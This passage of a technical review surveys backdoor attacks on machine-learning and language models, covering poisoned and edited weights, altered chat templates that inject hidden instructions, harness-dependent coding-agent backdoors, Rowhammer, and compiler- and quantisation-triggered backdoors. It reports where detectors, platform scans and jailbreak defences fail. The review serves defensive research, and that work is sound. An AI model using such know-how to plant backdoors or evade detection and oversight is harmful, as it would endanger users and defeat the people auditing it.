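Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that the defender knows the bad behaviour and wants to find its trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered triggers from models with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

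The requirements decide who can use each method:

| Method | What it examines | Clean data needed | Trusted copy needed | Trigger or behaviour known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Outputs and gradients | Labelled pictures | No | No |
| BAIT | Output probabilities | About 20 prompts | No | No, but the target must be a fixed text |
| Microsoft's scanner | Outputs and attention | Generic prompts | No | No, but the final test suits one type of behaviour |
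| Linear probe | Activations | Contrasting prompts | No | No, but a triggered prompt must arrive |
| Autoencoder on differences | Activations of two models | Ordinary prompts | The original model | Yes, to choose the feature |
| Graph inspection | Computation graph | None | Only to compare graphs | No |
| File fingerprint | Stored parameters | None | An approved fingerprint | No |

### Weights edited directly

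Evidence is mixed on whether weight inspection catches directly edited weights. In two of the six infected models in the Neural Cleanse experiments, the attackers had edited the weights directly, retuning selected neurons without access to the original training set. The detector flagged both models, although the triggers it recovered were much smaller than the real ones and in different parts of the image.

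These two models were also easier to repair. Further training on clean pictures reduced their attack success rates from 99.9% to 10.9% and from 97.6% to zero. The four backdoors that came from poisoned data still worked at least 93% of the time after the same training. Wang and colleagues had to add correctly labelled pictures containing the recovered trigger to remove those backdoors, which brought the rate below 7% in every model.

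Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector did little better than guessing against a more careful attacker, who adjusted the weights directly. Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors are a third case, in which the failure of detection follows from a theorem and its hardness assumption rather than from an experiment.

Published attacks on language models edit a single word's representation or a small group of internal weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor through fine-tuning, and they poisoned models only in that way. The first step of their scanner recovers memorised poisoned text, so it would find nothing if an edit did not make the model memorise any. The scanner may therefore miss such edits, but this has not been measured.

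Few of these methods inspect only the parameters, though the sum-of-squares test that Bogdanov and colleagues give for their own backdoor does. More simply, a defender with a trusted copy of the model can compare the two files number by number. This reveals any edit but not whether it is malicious, so it helps little when the supplier has legitimately fine-tuned the model.

### Backdoors in the architecture

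A malicious branch in the architecture appears in the computation graph and need not affect the learned weights. In an experiment by Langford and colleagues, such a branch survived a complete reset and clean retraining. The experiment did not measure whether any detector could find the branch.

The branch's visibility depends on its design. Childress and colleagues distinguish an isolated path that bypasses the normal computation, a path that shares layers with the normal computation, and fragments spread over several layers that must all activate together. Graph inspection can find an obvious extra path. When the branch is split into fragments, no single component looks malicious, and Childress and colleagues report that comparing graphs or grouping activations often fails.

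They also write that trigger reconstruction rarely deals with backdoors in a model's structure. That may be right in practice, but it doesn't follow from the pipeline argument. Neural Cleanse runs the whole model, so the search includes any malicious branch in the inspected file. The difficulty more likely lies in the gradients, because a branch that outputs exactly zero until the full trigger is present provides no gradient to guide the search. Only an experiment on such models could show how often this happens.

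Automated graph scanners already run on public model collections. Childress and colleagues describe one, Protect AI's Guardian, that has labelled published models as containing architectural backdoors. No public analysis has shown that anyone can activate the flagged branches, so the reports can't be used to estimate the scanner's true or false positive rate.

### A backdoor confined to a memory component

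Some recent language models use short sequences of tokens to look up values in a large table of learned values. A gate controls how much of each value enters the rest of the computation. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *BADENGRAM* that an attacker can put a whole backdoor into this memory component without changing the computation graph or the other weights, known as the backbone.

In a small test model, the backdoor had an attack success rate of 96.6% and activated on 0.1% of matching inputs without the trigger. Fogel and colleagues then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, by changing 0.019% of them. On one set of harmful requests, the altered model complied 47.8% of the time with the trigger and 0.9% without it. On another set, the figures were 64.0% and 0%. The changes to the large model affected only the parts that process retrieved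 values, so checking the memory table would not have revealed them either.

A defender who examines only the backbone will miss this attack, because the backbone is identical in the clean and altered models. Broader weight inspection could still detect it, since the altered numbers are in the model file and affect the activations. When Fogel and colleagues replaced the retrieved values in the small model with clean ones, the attack success rate dropped to 0.15%. That intervention needed both the trigger and a clean copy, but it shows that there is a signal for a detector to find. Fogel and colleagues ran neither a trigger scanner nor an activation detector, so a coverage table should list both as "untested".

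They did test a fingerprint check, which compares each part of the model file with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the clean Qwen model and rejected the altered one, identifying exactly the six groups of weights that the attack had changed. The check would accept a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it. It would also accept one that turns harmful only after quantisation or compilation, because the signed file is the one the publisher meant to release.

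## Experiments on black-box detection and attacks at inference

Defenders who can only query a model can audit it before it is used or screen its inputs while it is in service. An audit uses test queries to assess the model as a whole. It can keep a bad model out of service, but it has to provoke the bad behaviour without knowing the trigger. A screen classifies each input as it arrives. It doesn't need to search for the trigger, because the attacker supplies it, but it has to detect it immediately, often within milliseconds.

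### The odds of meeting a trigger by chance

The simplest audit is to send many varied queries and watch for misbehaviour. If each query independently has a probability p of activating the backdoor, the chance that at least one of N queries does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If one query in 100,000 contains the trigger, an audit of 10,000 queries has a 9.5% chance of activating the backdoor. A 95% chance requires about 300,000 queries. No feasible number of queries would help against a trigger like ImpNet's 300-bit image pattern.

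The formula is also optimistic. The probability p depends on the tester's queries, not on what real users send. An attacker can choose a phrase that customers often type but that never occurs in a standard test set, so p is zero for the tester however large N is. The tester must also notice when the backdoor has worked. If the tester notices only a fraction a of the time, p in the formula becomes a × p. A wrong answer in fluent prose is easy to overlook unless the tester already knows the right one.

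Better audits avoid guessing the trigger. BAIT, for example, looks for the attacker's target text and needs only output probabilities. Some published comparisons list Neural Cleanse as a black-box method, but it needs gradients, which online services don't normally provide.

### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built a screen around the main strength of a backdoor trigger. A good trigger works on almost any picture, so it should keep working when a defender spoils the picture. The screen handles each incoming picture as follows:

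1. Make N copies of the picture (100 in most of the experiments).
2. Blend each copy with a different clean picture, chosen at random from a set that the defender has kept back.
3. Run every blend through the model, which gives each class i a probability yᵢ.
4. Calculate the entropy of each blend's probabilities, H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ. This is zero when the model is certain of one class and highest when all classes are equally likely.
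5. Average the N entropies, and flag the picture if the average is below a threshold.

For instance, a stop sign blended with another road sign might get probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes, which gives an entropy of 1.49. With a trigger on the stop sign, the same blend might get 0.98 for "speed limit" and 0.01 for each of the others, an entropy of 0.16. If the other blends behave similarly, a threshold of 0.5 separates the two pictures.

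Gao and colleagues describe this as measuring how much the predicted class varies from blend to blend, but the formula averages the model's uncertainty about the class of each blend. The two are usually correlated. However, if the model confidently gave each blend of a clean picture a different label, the entropy would be low and the screen would flag the picture by mistake.

The defender sets the threshold using clean pictures alone. In one test on CIFAR-10, the entropies of these pictures had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a threshold of about 0.27 should give a false positive rate of 1%.

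Each of the main tests used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP caught every triggered picture on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. It caught 98.15% of handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, and 99.25% at a false positive rate of 3%. It also worked in two situations that defeat Neural Cleanse, catching every picture when the trigger covered the whole image and at least 99.9% when each of the ten classes had its own trigger. On the traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and the check then took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the classification itself.

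STRIP is excellent at detecting triggers that work on any picture, but triggers that work only on certain classes are much harder for it to detect. Gao and colleagues built one that succeeded 98.2% of the time on seven classes but at most 19.7% of the time on two others. The entropies of triggered and clean pictures still differed somewhat, but a defender would need triggered examples to use this difference, and usually has none.

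STRIP also failed to detect a backdoor built into the model's architecture. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that STRIP flagged none of 20 test pictures, with or without the trigger. The test is too small to give a reliable detection rate, because a screen that caught one triggered picture in eight would still miss all 20 about 7% of the time.

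### Using the same measurement to audit a model

Gao and colleagues also tested STRIP against an attacker who knows about it. They trained a backdoored model so that blending had a similar effect on triggered and clean pictures. The model's attack success rate was 99.95%, and STRIP could no longer separate triggered pictures from clean ones.

But the training also pushed the entropy of clean pictures above 3.0 in every case, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. The average for an ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger was 1.11. A defender could therefore blend clean pictures with one another and reject the whole model if the spread of entropies looks abnormal. This audit requires queries, clean pictures and some idea of what entropy is normal for the task, but not the trigger. Gao and colleagues saw the same abnormal pattern on traffic signs, but they did not measure how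 often the audit would reject a harmless model.

A year later, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) removed the side effect in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. They altered a digit classifier so that the entropies of both clean and triggered pictures closely matched those of clean pictures in the original model. This left little for the screen or the audit to detect. Matching the entropies reduced clean accuracy (97.4% instead of 99.1%) and the attack's success rate (95.2% instead of almost 100%). Someone who knew the original model's accuracy might notice the drop of nearly two points, but a customer who had never seen the original would have no reason to be suspicious.

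### Adversarial inputs need no backdoor

An attacker can also fool a model that nobody has tampered with. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker changes each number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that raises the score. Each change adds 0.0005 to the score, but together they add 1.54, which may well be enough to change the label. A person would hardly notice the change in the picture. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03.

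Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in 2014. Many neural networks, though nonlinear, respond almost linearly to small changes, and a larger picture gives the attacker more pixel values to change. The example also shows why a model can cope with random noise, pass its accuracy tests and still be easy to fool on purpose.

Adversarial inputs can fool a model without poisoned data or altered weights, so a clean dataset and an intact model file do not rule out the attack. Researchers have found such inputs for practically every ordinary image classifier they have attacked. Special training can make a model harder to fool, but it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate and has not solved the problem.

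Detecting adversarial inputs requires screening, and STRIP seems poorly suited to it. An adversarial change is usually made for one image, so blending that image with others would probably destroy the effect, and the entropy would look normal. Some detectors of adversarial inputs look for the opposite sign, a prediction that changes too easily when the input changes slightly. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP only on backdoor triggers.

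Detectors of adversarial inputs have a poor record against attackers who know about them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten published detectors and bypassed all of them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues bypassed thirteen newer defences of various kinds, most of which had already been tested to some extent against adaptive attackers. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences that protect language models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the attack success rates reported in most of the original evaluations were near zero.

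A published detection rate for adversarial inputs is worth little unless the testers tried hard to beat the detector. A detector may still be useful, since it stops careless attackers and makes careful ones work harder.

### Altered chat templates

Screens can also fail when the attack doesn't arrive in the user's input. A language model reads a conversation as one continuous stream of text, so it needs markers that show who wrote what. A chat template, which is a short program distributed with the model's weights, runs before every answer to add these markers.

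Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered chat templates to add a hidden instruction when a user's message contained a certain phrase, but left the weights and training data clean. They tested 18 models from seven families with clean and altered templates, each with and without the phrase.

Accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average when the altered template was used and the trigger was present. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. When the backdoor was inactive, accuracy changed by 1.7 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, the instruction was to insert a link chosen by the attacker. The models did this about 90% of the time with the trigger and never without it. The rate with the trigger was lower when the link had to be hidden or encoded.

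Models that followed instructions well tended to be easier to exploit. Among the Llama models, triggered accuracy was 19.2% for the smallest and 0.2% for the largest. Fogel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that better instruction-following causes this.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, the largest model hub, to test whether a public platform would detect them. The hub's automated scans look for malware, unsafe file loading and known malicious patterns in model files. They flagged none of the models, which Fogel and colleagues then removed. The scans worked as intended, but an altered template is plain text made of ordinary commands. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in the platform. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, replied that users are responsible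 for checking what they download.

Filters on user input did little better. Fogel and colleagues ran altered templates through two test suites for AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one suite, a model with 8 billion parameters followed the attacker's instruction in 83.0% of tasks. Two defences that put markers or reminders around untrusted text left the rate at 78.7% and 82.0%. A third reduced it to 36.2% but stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks. All three were designed for malicious text from users, documents or tools, but here the template placed the instruction in the model's trusted system prompt, where developers normally set the rules.

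Reading the template is a more promising defence. Fogel and colleagues released a program that compares the template in a downloaded file with the original publisher's version and shows every changed line. The program needs a trustworthy original, and it also flags the harmless changes that many companies make. Fogel and colleagues also suggest that hubs scan for the structure typical of these backdoors, but an attacker who expected this could disguise the structure.

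In April 2026, Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million files in the format studied, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A hub could plausibly have people review each template once, so that afterwards they would only need to review new ones.

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack that is easier to see in principle. It puts an instruction describing the trigger into every conversation and leaves the model to apply it. Anyone who printed the full text that the model receives would see the instruction, even without the trigger. In Fogel and colleagues' version, the instruction appears only when the trigger does, so printing ordinary conversations would not reveal it.

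Hugging Face's checks missed BadTemplate too. Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether each of 40 altered templates contained malicious instructions, repeating the question five times per template. It flagged five of the templates at least once, and 15 of its 200 answers (7.5%) were correct. It never flagged a clean template. The detection rate is surprisingly low for instructions written in plain language. A current model might do much better, but Wang and colleagues used only GPT-4o as the judge.

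A query-based audit could find either attack if its queries happened to include the trigger. Fogel and colleagues chose trigger phrases that users would type naturally, so customers may activate such a backdoor long before a tester does.

### Changing the weights in memory

Attackers can leave the model file alone and change the copy loaded into memory. Costales and colleagues did this with software, assuming an attacker who already controlled the machine. They changed roughly 0.002% of the parameters in a CIFAR-10 classifier that had about 46 million. The attack success rate was 92.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.2%.

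Other attacks exploit a weakness of memory chips called Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of memory cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. An attacker may need only an ordinary account on a shared machine. But choosing which bits to flip is difficult because few cells are vulnerable and their positions differ from chip to chip. Unintended flips can also ruin the model or the backdoor.

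In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) first mapped which bits would flip on a particular chip, then designed the backdoor around them. On three memory chips and two CIFAR-10 classifiers, they report attack success rates close to 90% with clean accuracy above 83%. This makes memory attacks look more practical than they did in earlier work, which often assumed that an attacker could flip any bit. But the attacker still has to share the victim's machine, know the model and influence where its weights are placed in memory.

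Graphics cards are also vulnerable. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes bit flips in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 card that significantly reduced the accuracy of models running on it. This attack is much easier to notice because it does general damage without a trigger, so any regular test with known answers would reveal a large drop in accuracy.

By the pipeline rule, neither data sanitisation nor inspection of the stored file can reveal these changes. A defender with access to the machine could compare the weights in memory with the file. Restarting the program from a clean file removes the changes, although the attacker may be able to repeat them.

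Queries could also help detect altered weights without finding the trigger. A defender can record the model's exact scores on a few fixed inputs when it starts, then send the same inputs every hour. Altered weights will usually shift some of those scores, even if every label stays the same. The defender must allow for small rounding differences, and the check is much weaker if the service returns only labels. Costales and colleagues tested their attack only against STRIP, which their adapted version evaded, so it is still unclear how well repeated queries work in practice.

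### Backdoors tied to agent software

A model's behaviour can also depend on the program around it. Coding agents run inside software called a harness, which gives the model instructions and a list of available tools, and carries out the actions it requests. *Compositional Threat Analysis* argues that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify it for use in a different harness, because the trigger may depend on the harness's tools or permissions. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) have now demonstrated this in *Kerkoporta*.

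Researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to request a harmful command when a trigger appeared in something the agent read, such as a file. The agent's harness then ran the command. The poisoned training examples came only from Claude Code, but the backdoor also worked in other harnesses. In Claude Code, it succeeded in 97.0% of trials with the smaller model and 91.0% with the larger. In Codex, which handles commands differently, the rates were 37.3% and 63.0%. A tester who used only Codex would therefore have underestimated the danger, even though the attacker had not tried to hide the backdoor there.

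Syros and colleagues then made the backdoor depend on the harness. It was meant to activate only if the trigger was present and the harness also offered a particular tool found in Claude Code. The table shows how often each model requested the harmful command:

| Where the model ran | 4B model, trigger present | 4B model, no trigger | 9B model, trigger present | 9B model, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
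| Claude Code with the tool | 62.8% | 0% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Code without the tool | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Pi, another harness | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |

A tester who knew the exact trigger but ran the model in Pi would have seen no harmful response. In the formula for random testing, a is then zero, so the chance of detection stays at zero however many triggered queries the tester sends. Even the right harness isn't enough if the tester removes some of its tools to simplify the test. A useful audit has to reproduce the version, tools, permissions and settings that the agent will have when deployed.

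The larger model requested the harmful command in 2% of trials in Pi without a trigger, a mistake that could expose it to a tester. If that rate held for the tester's own tasks, 100 independent trials would have an 87% chance of producing at least one such request. However, the 2% rate is based on very few events, and the smaller model made no such mistakes, so this is not a reliable way to detect the attack.

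Ordinary performance tests would not have raised suspicion. Fine-tuning made the models somewhat worse at coding, but further training on legitimate tasks restored most of the lost performance. After this training, the smaller model with the version of the backdoor that was not tied to a harness scored 35.6% on one coding benchmark, compared with 31.0% for the clean model, and the attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time.

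The main experiments measured the attack and did not test a detector. The models had learned to mention the trigger in their written reasoning before acting on it. When Syros and colleagues left these mentions out of the training examples, the attack success rate on unfamiliar code fell to 1% or less. A detector that checks the reasoning might therefore catch this version of the attack. It would be less reliable against other backdoors, since researchers have trained models to produce an attacker's output while their reasoning appears harmless.

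Checking the commands themselves doesn't depend on the reasoning or the trigger. A harness that requires a person's approval to delete a project or contact an unknown server can prevent the damage without detecting the backdoor.

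## Experiments on compilers and optimised execution

The agent backdoors that Syros and colleagues built depended on the software around the model. A backdoor can also depend on how a computer carries out the model's arithmetic. A malicious compiler can add a backdoor to a clean model, and an honest compiler can activate one that an attacker has prepared in the model file. In related attacks, quantisation or a particular chip activates the backdoor instead.

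### Why a compiled model gives slightly different answers

Deep learning compilers gain some of their speed by changing the order of calculations. Because computers round each intermediate result, the new order can change the last digits of the answer. This can happen when the compiler fuses operations or splits a long sum among processor cores, which each add up a share before the program combines the results.

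Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, squared 10,000 numbers, all equal to 0.01, and added the results on two Nvidia graphics cards. The exact answer is 1. The A100 returned 0.99999994 and the H100 returned 0.99999905, because the cards grouped the additions differently.

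A difference this small changes a classifier's label only when the two highest scores are almost tied. If compilation changes each score by at most δ, the label can't change as long as the gap between the top two scores is more than 2δ. When δ is a millionth, a gap of 0.001 is more than enough, and ordinary inputs rarely have a smaller one. Attacks that use compilers that haven't been tampered with make this tiny difference change the label on inputs the attacker has chosen.

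### A malicious compiler

A malicious compiler can add code, so it doesn't need rounding differences. Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, so that it built their ImpNet backdoor into the models it compiled. The attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy did not fall. BadNets reduced clean accuracy by 2.4% on average in the studies they used for comparison, although those studies used different models and datasets.

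ImpNet achieves perfect scores because its added code tests for an exact pattern and leaves the output unchanged if the pattern is absent, whereas BadNets has to learn its trigger from examples and does so imperfectly. ImpNet's code also had a negligible effect on running time and memory, so measuring accuracy or speed would not expose the backdoor.

Nobody could find ImpNet's 300-bit image trigger by guessing, but a defender who knows the form of its 22-bit text trigger could find it with an automated search. Clifford and colleagues found no matches for the text trigger in all of Wikipedia, so testing on ordinary text is very unlikely to activate the backdoor.

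A defender can also examine the compiled program. Clifford and colleagues compiled an infected version of BERT, a language model, and opened it in Ghidra, a tool that translates machine code into something closer to source code. The backdoor had not changed the program's top-level structure. It had added about 600 lines to a function of roughly 12,000 lines, which now called three extra functions that tested for the trigger. The whole program was tens of thousands of lines long.

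The names of the three functions showed what they did, but a defender can't rely on that. An attacker who distributes a finished program can remove the names, and Ghidra had already given generic names to 114 functions because it couldn't recover the originals. Finding 600 extra lines is much easier with a clean build of the same model for comparison, but a clean build requires a compiler the defender can trust.

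### An honest compiler and a crafted model

Chen and colleagues did not modify any compiler. They crafted models that amplify the rounding difference inside the network until it is large enough to change the label, but only when the input contains the trigger. They tested six image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime), each on a CPU and a GPU. The results for a small CIFAR-10 classifier, which they compiled with PyTorch's compiler for the GPU, show the pattern:

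| Input | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 87.65% labelled correctly | 87.65% labelled correctly |
| Triggered pictures | 10.80% given the attacker's label | 100% given the attacker's label |

The 10.80% does not indicate a working backdoor, because a tenth of the test pictures belong to the attacker's class and a clean model gives about the same figure. The attack shows up only in the bottom right cell, which a tester can't fill in without running the compiled model on a picture containing the trigger.

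Across all 36 combinations of model, compiler and hardware, the attack success rate after compilation was between 96.64% and 100%. Chen and colleagues also reached 100% with two other compilers and 99% with text classifiers.

Comparing a model's labels before and after compilation on clean test pictures does not expose the attack. The crafted models' labels changed on at most 9 in 10,000 pictures, while those of clean models changed on up to 6 in 10,000.

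An attacker can also target a single configuration. One crafted model had an attack success rate of 99.79% with PyTorch's compiler on the GPU, but stayed at the clean model's level in the other five combinations of compiler and hardware. Even a tester who knew the trigger would have missed the attack if they had compiled the model for a CPU.

### Detectors before and after the change

Chen and colleagues ran four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, on their models before compilation. The crafted models' scores resembled those of clean models, while an ordinary backdoored model's scores stood out. The trigger did not yet work at that stage, so a method that looks for a working trigger had little to find. Chen and colleagues did not run them on the compiled models, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack defeats all four detectors.

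STRIP needs only output probabilities, so a defender could use it on the compiled program. STRIP is good at catching triggers that work on nearly every picture, as this one does, so it might well succeed against an attacker who had not prepared for it. Neural Cleanse would be harder to use because it needs gradients, which compiled programs usually can't provide. A coverage table should record all four detectors as untested after compilation.

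*Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested whether defences could still detect a backdoor after a model was quantised. Pandey and Ye used a BadNets backdoor, which works at any precision, and adapted five defences to judge whole models on two image datasets. The detection rate was 20% at full precision and zero after quantisation to 8-bit integers, although the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

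The 20% detection rate is two detections in ten tests, with five defences each tested on two datasets. Most of the defences had failed before quantisation, so the study provides little evidence about how much quantisation harms a working detector. Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in a traffic sign model at simulated 4-bit precision but missed it on CIFAR-10. Rounding interferes with gradients, which may explain some of the failures.

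The design of an earlier study, *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), is more useful for this purpose because it tests four detectors on both the full-precision and quantised versions of a model whose backdoor appears only after quantisation. Two of the detectors, ABS and MNTD, were unreliable even against triggers that work on images of any class.

### Optimised language models

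In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang and colleagues tested their attack on seven open-weight language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used four tasks in which each question had two possible answers: judging the sentiment of a review, deciding whether a medical treatment is safe, deciding whether a robot should carry out an action, and choosing between two software tools.

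They used three kinds of optimisation. Inductor is the part of PyTorch's compiler that generates fast code. CUDA Graphs records a sequence of operations on a graphics card and replays it to save time. The third kind was quantisation to 8-bit integers (INT8). The table gives averages over all the models and tasks:

| Optimisation | Clean input, eager: correct | Clean input, optimised: correct | Trigger, eager: attacker's answer | Trigger, optimised: attacker's answer |
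|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductor | 100% | 100% | 11% | 85% |
| CUDA Graphs | 98% | 98% | 41% | 62% |
| INT8 | 100% | 100% | 4% | 95% |

The INT8 and Inductor results are strong evidence that the attack works, but the 62% average for CUDA Graphs is much less convincing. Where there are two possible answers, a model that guesses gives the attacker's answer half the time, and here the trigger already produced it 41% of the time without optimisation. Wang and colleagues state the 62% figure, but their individual results average about 60%. They explain that replaying recorded operations doesn't by itself change the arithmetic, so the attack can exploit only indirect differences.

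An attacker may not know which software the victim will use. Wang and colleagues therefore took the models they had crafted for Inductor and ran them in vLLM, a popular system for serving language models. The average attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 55.3%. It was at least 50% in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task, but 50% is no better than guessing. Transfer to other software is possible but unpredictable, since one model kept a high success rate on three tasks while another lost nearly all of the backdoor.

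The individual rates are also uncertain. Each test set had 80 questions, and Wang and colleagues trained each model only once per setting. The same 8-billion-parameter model averaged about 60% under Inductor in the main experiments and 73.8% in a separate robustness test. Rates in that second test ranged from 57.8% to 82.5% across changes to the compiler mode, prompt format and trigger wording or position, so the attack does not require an exact copy of the attacker's setup.

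### Backdoors that depend on the chip

Changing the chip can have the same effect as compiling the model. Möller and colleagues crafted image classifiers that gave a chosen picture, with no added trigger, one label on one graphics card and a different label on another. Their attack makes the two labels' scores for that picture so close that rounding differences between the cards determine the label.

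Möller and colleagues tested three classifiers on five Nvidia devices, with 100 attempts for each pair of devices. The success rate was above 94% for every pair except one, where the classifier's results were identical to the last bit and the attack had no difference to exploit. The crafted models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. For most devices and models, the researchers could also produce the wrong label on one device and the right label on all the others more than 90% of the time.

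This backdoor is narrower than the one by Chen and colleagues because it affects only particular pictures, not every picture that carries a mark. It became ineffective when Möller and colleagues tried to include more than four pictures in one model. But it is harder to find with queries, because a tester would need one of those exact pictures and the right pair of devices. An engineer who repeated a suspicious decision on a development machine might get the correct label and put the original error down to chance.

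### Backdoors that quantisation activates

Quantisation changes a model far more than reordering a sum does. A simple version replaces each weight w with

s × round(w / s)

where s is the step size. If s is 0.1, then 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore turn into the same quantised model. An attacker can choose one that behaves well, although the quantised model they all share is malicious.

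*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated backdoors triggered by quantisation in two models that translate English into Ukrainian. The malicious versions swapped friend and enemy in military messages. The 16-bit models made no such errors in the tests, but after quantisation the swap appeared in up to 85.02% of cases. The test messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn than with real messages.

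The backdoor needs no secret phrase, which makes it easier to catch than ImpNet. Anyone who tested the quantised translator on messages about friendly and enemy forces would see the errors quickly. Dardini and colleagues' attack relies on a team testing the 16-bit version thoroughly and not repeating the tests after quantisation. Switching to a quantisation method the attacker did not expect isn't a dependable defence, because how well the attack survived depended on the method and the model, and could not be predicted from the number of bits alone.

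The basic effect also appears in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), which describes a replication of an earlier attack on image classifiers, with a success rate above 90% at 8-bit precision.

An attacker can also corrupt the quantisation tool, as ImpNet corrupts the compiler. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that plants a backdoor by choosing how the tool rounds weights. The original full-precision file stays clean, so inspecting it won't reveal the backdoor. A defender could quantise the same file with a trusted tool and compare the results, but a difference wouldn't prove an attack, because some legitimate tools also round some weights away from the nearest value to preserve more accuracy.

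### Fine-tuning, higher precision and noise

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies on their language models. They added random noise to the model's internal representation of the input, ran the model at higher precision, and fine-tuned its later layers on a small set of trusted examples. The table shows how often the trigger still produced the attacker's answer under optimisation, averaged over the seven models:

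| Remedy | Inductor | INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 95% |
| Noise | 47% | 72% |
| Higher precision | 77% | 95% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 0.6% | 24% |

Fine-tuning was clearly the most effective of the three defences. According to the paper's summary, the defences reduced the attack success rate to at most 2%, but this is true only of fine-tuning under Inductor. After fine-tuning, the highest rate for any model was 13% under CUDA Graphs and 50% under INT8. A team that fine-tunes a model and then quantises it still has to test the quantised version.

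Noise worked much better on some models than on others. Under Inductor, it reduced the rate from 92% to 25% on one model but only from 79% to 78% on another. It also lowered one model's clean accuracy from 100% to 83%.

Higher precision left most of the attack in place under Inductor, but it also raised the rate at which the trigger produced the attacker's answer in eager execution from 11% to 77%. This turned a hidden backdoor into an ordinary one, which is still dangerous but more likely to be found by a check before deployment.

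Fine-tuning was less successful against the image classifiers that Chen and colleagues crafted. On two CIFAR-10 models, it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 24.43% and 18.39%, where a clean model would score about 10%. On a model with 100 classes, it reduced the rate from 99.99% to 4.78%, compared with 1.10% for a clean model.

The hardware backdoors were much more fragile. One step of training on clean data left 0% to 6% of them working, depending on the classifier, and after three steps less than 1% still worked. This is expected, because each attack needs one picture to stay extremely close to a tie, and almost any change to the weights will move it away.

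Noise also worked against the hardware backdoors once it was more than about 1,000 times the smallest change the number format can represent. Noise of that size is still much smaller than one step of brightness in an ordinary digital photograph, so it should reduce accuracy very little. Running the models partly at lower precision left about 10% to 25% of the backdoors working. Changing the number of pictures processed together stopped the attack completely in some configurations and had almost no effect in others.

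None of these tests involved an attacker who expected the remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can build a network that standard training does not change, so fine-tuning could fail completely against an attacker who prepared for it. None of the three remedies was designed to counter a malicious compiler. Fine-tuning can't remove ImpNet, because the compiler will add the backdoor again the next time it compiles the model.

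Some newer remedies are specific to quantisation. *ReQOR* (2026) describes a repair that uses the full-precision model as a reference. That model's weights are part of the attack, but its behaviour is harmless, so the defender can run the full-precision and quantised versions on a few ordinary prompts and correct the internal changes that quantisation introduced. The defender doesn't need to know the attack or have any malicious examples. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes a removal method based on task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts differences between sets of weights.

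### Checking live answers against a reference

Comparing a model's outputs before and after compilation rarely reveals a backdoor on ordinary test inputs. A defender can do better by searching for inputs on which the two versions disagree. Chen and colleagues did this with popular public models by looking for inputs that produced near-ties. They did not test whether the search detects crafted models, and it would also find harmless disagreements.

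The other option is for a service to run each live query through both the optimised program and the original model in eager execution, and withhold the answer if the two differ. Like STRIP, this check doesn't have to find the trigger, because the attacker supplies it in the query. It could in principle catch both ImpNet and the crafted models, since in each case the original model answers a triggered input correctly. None of the experiments here measured how well it works.

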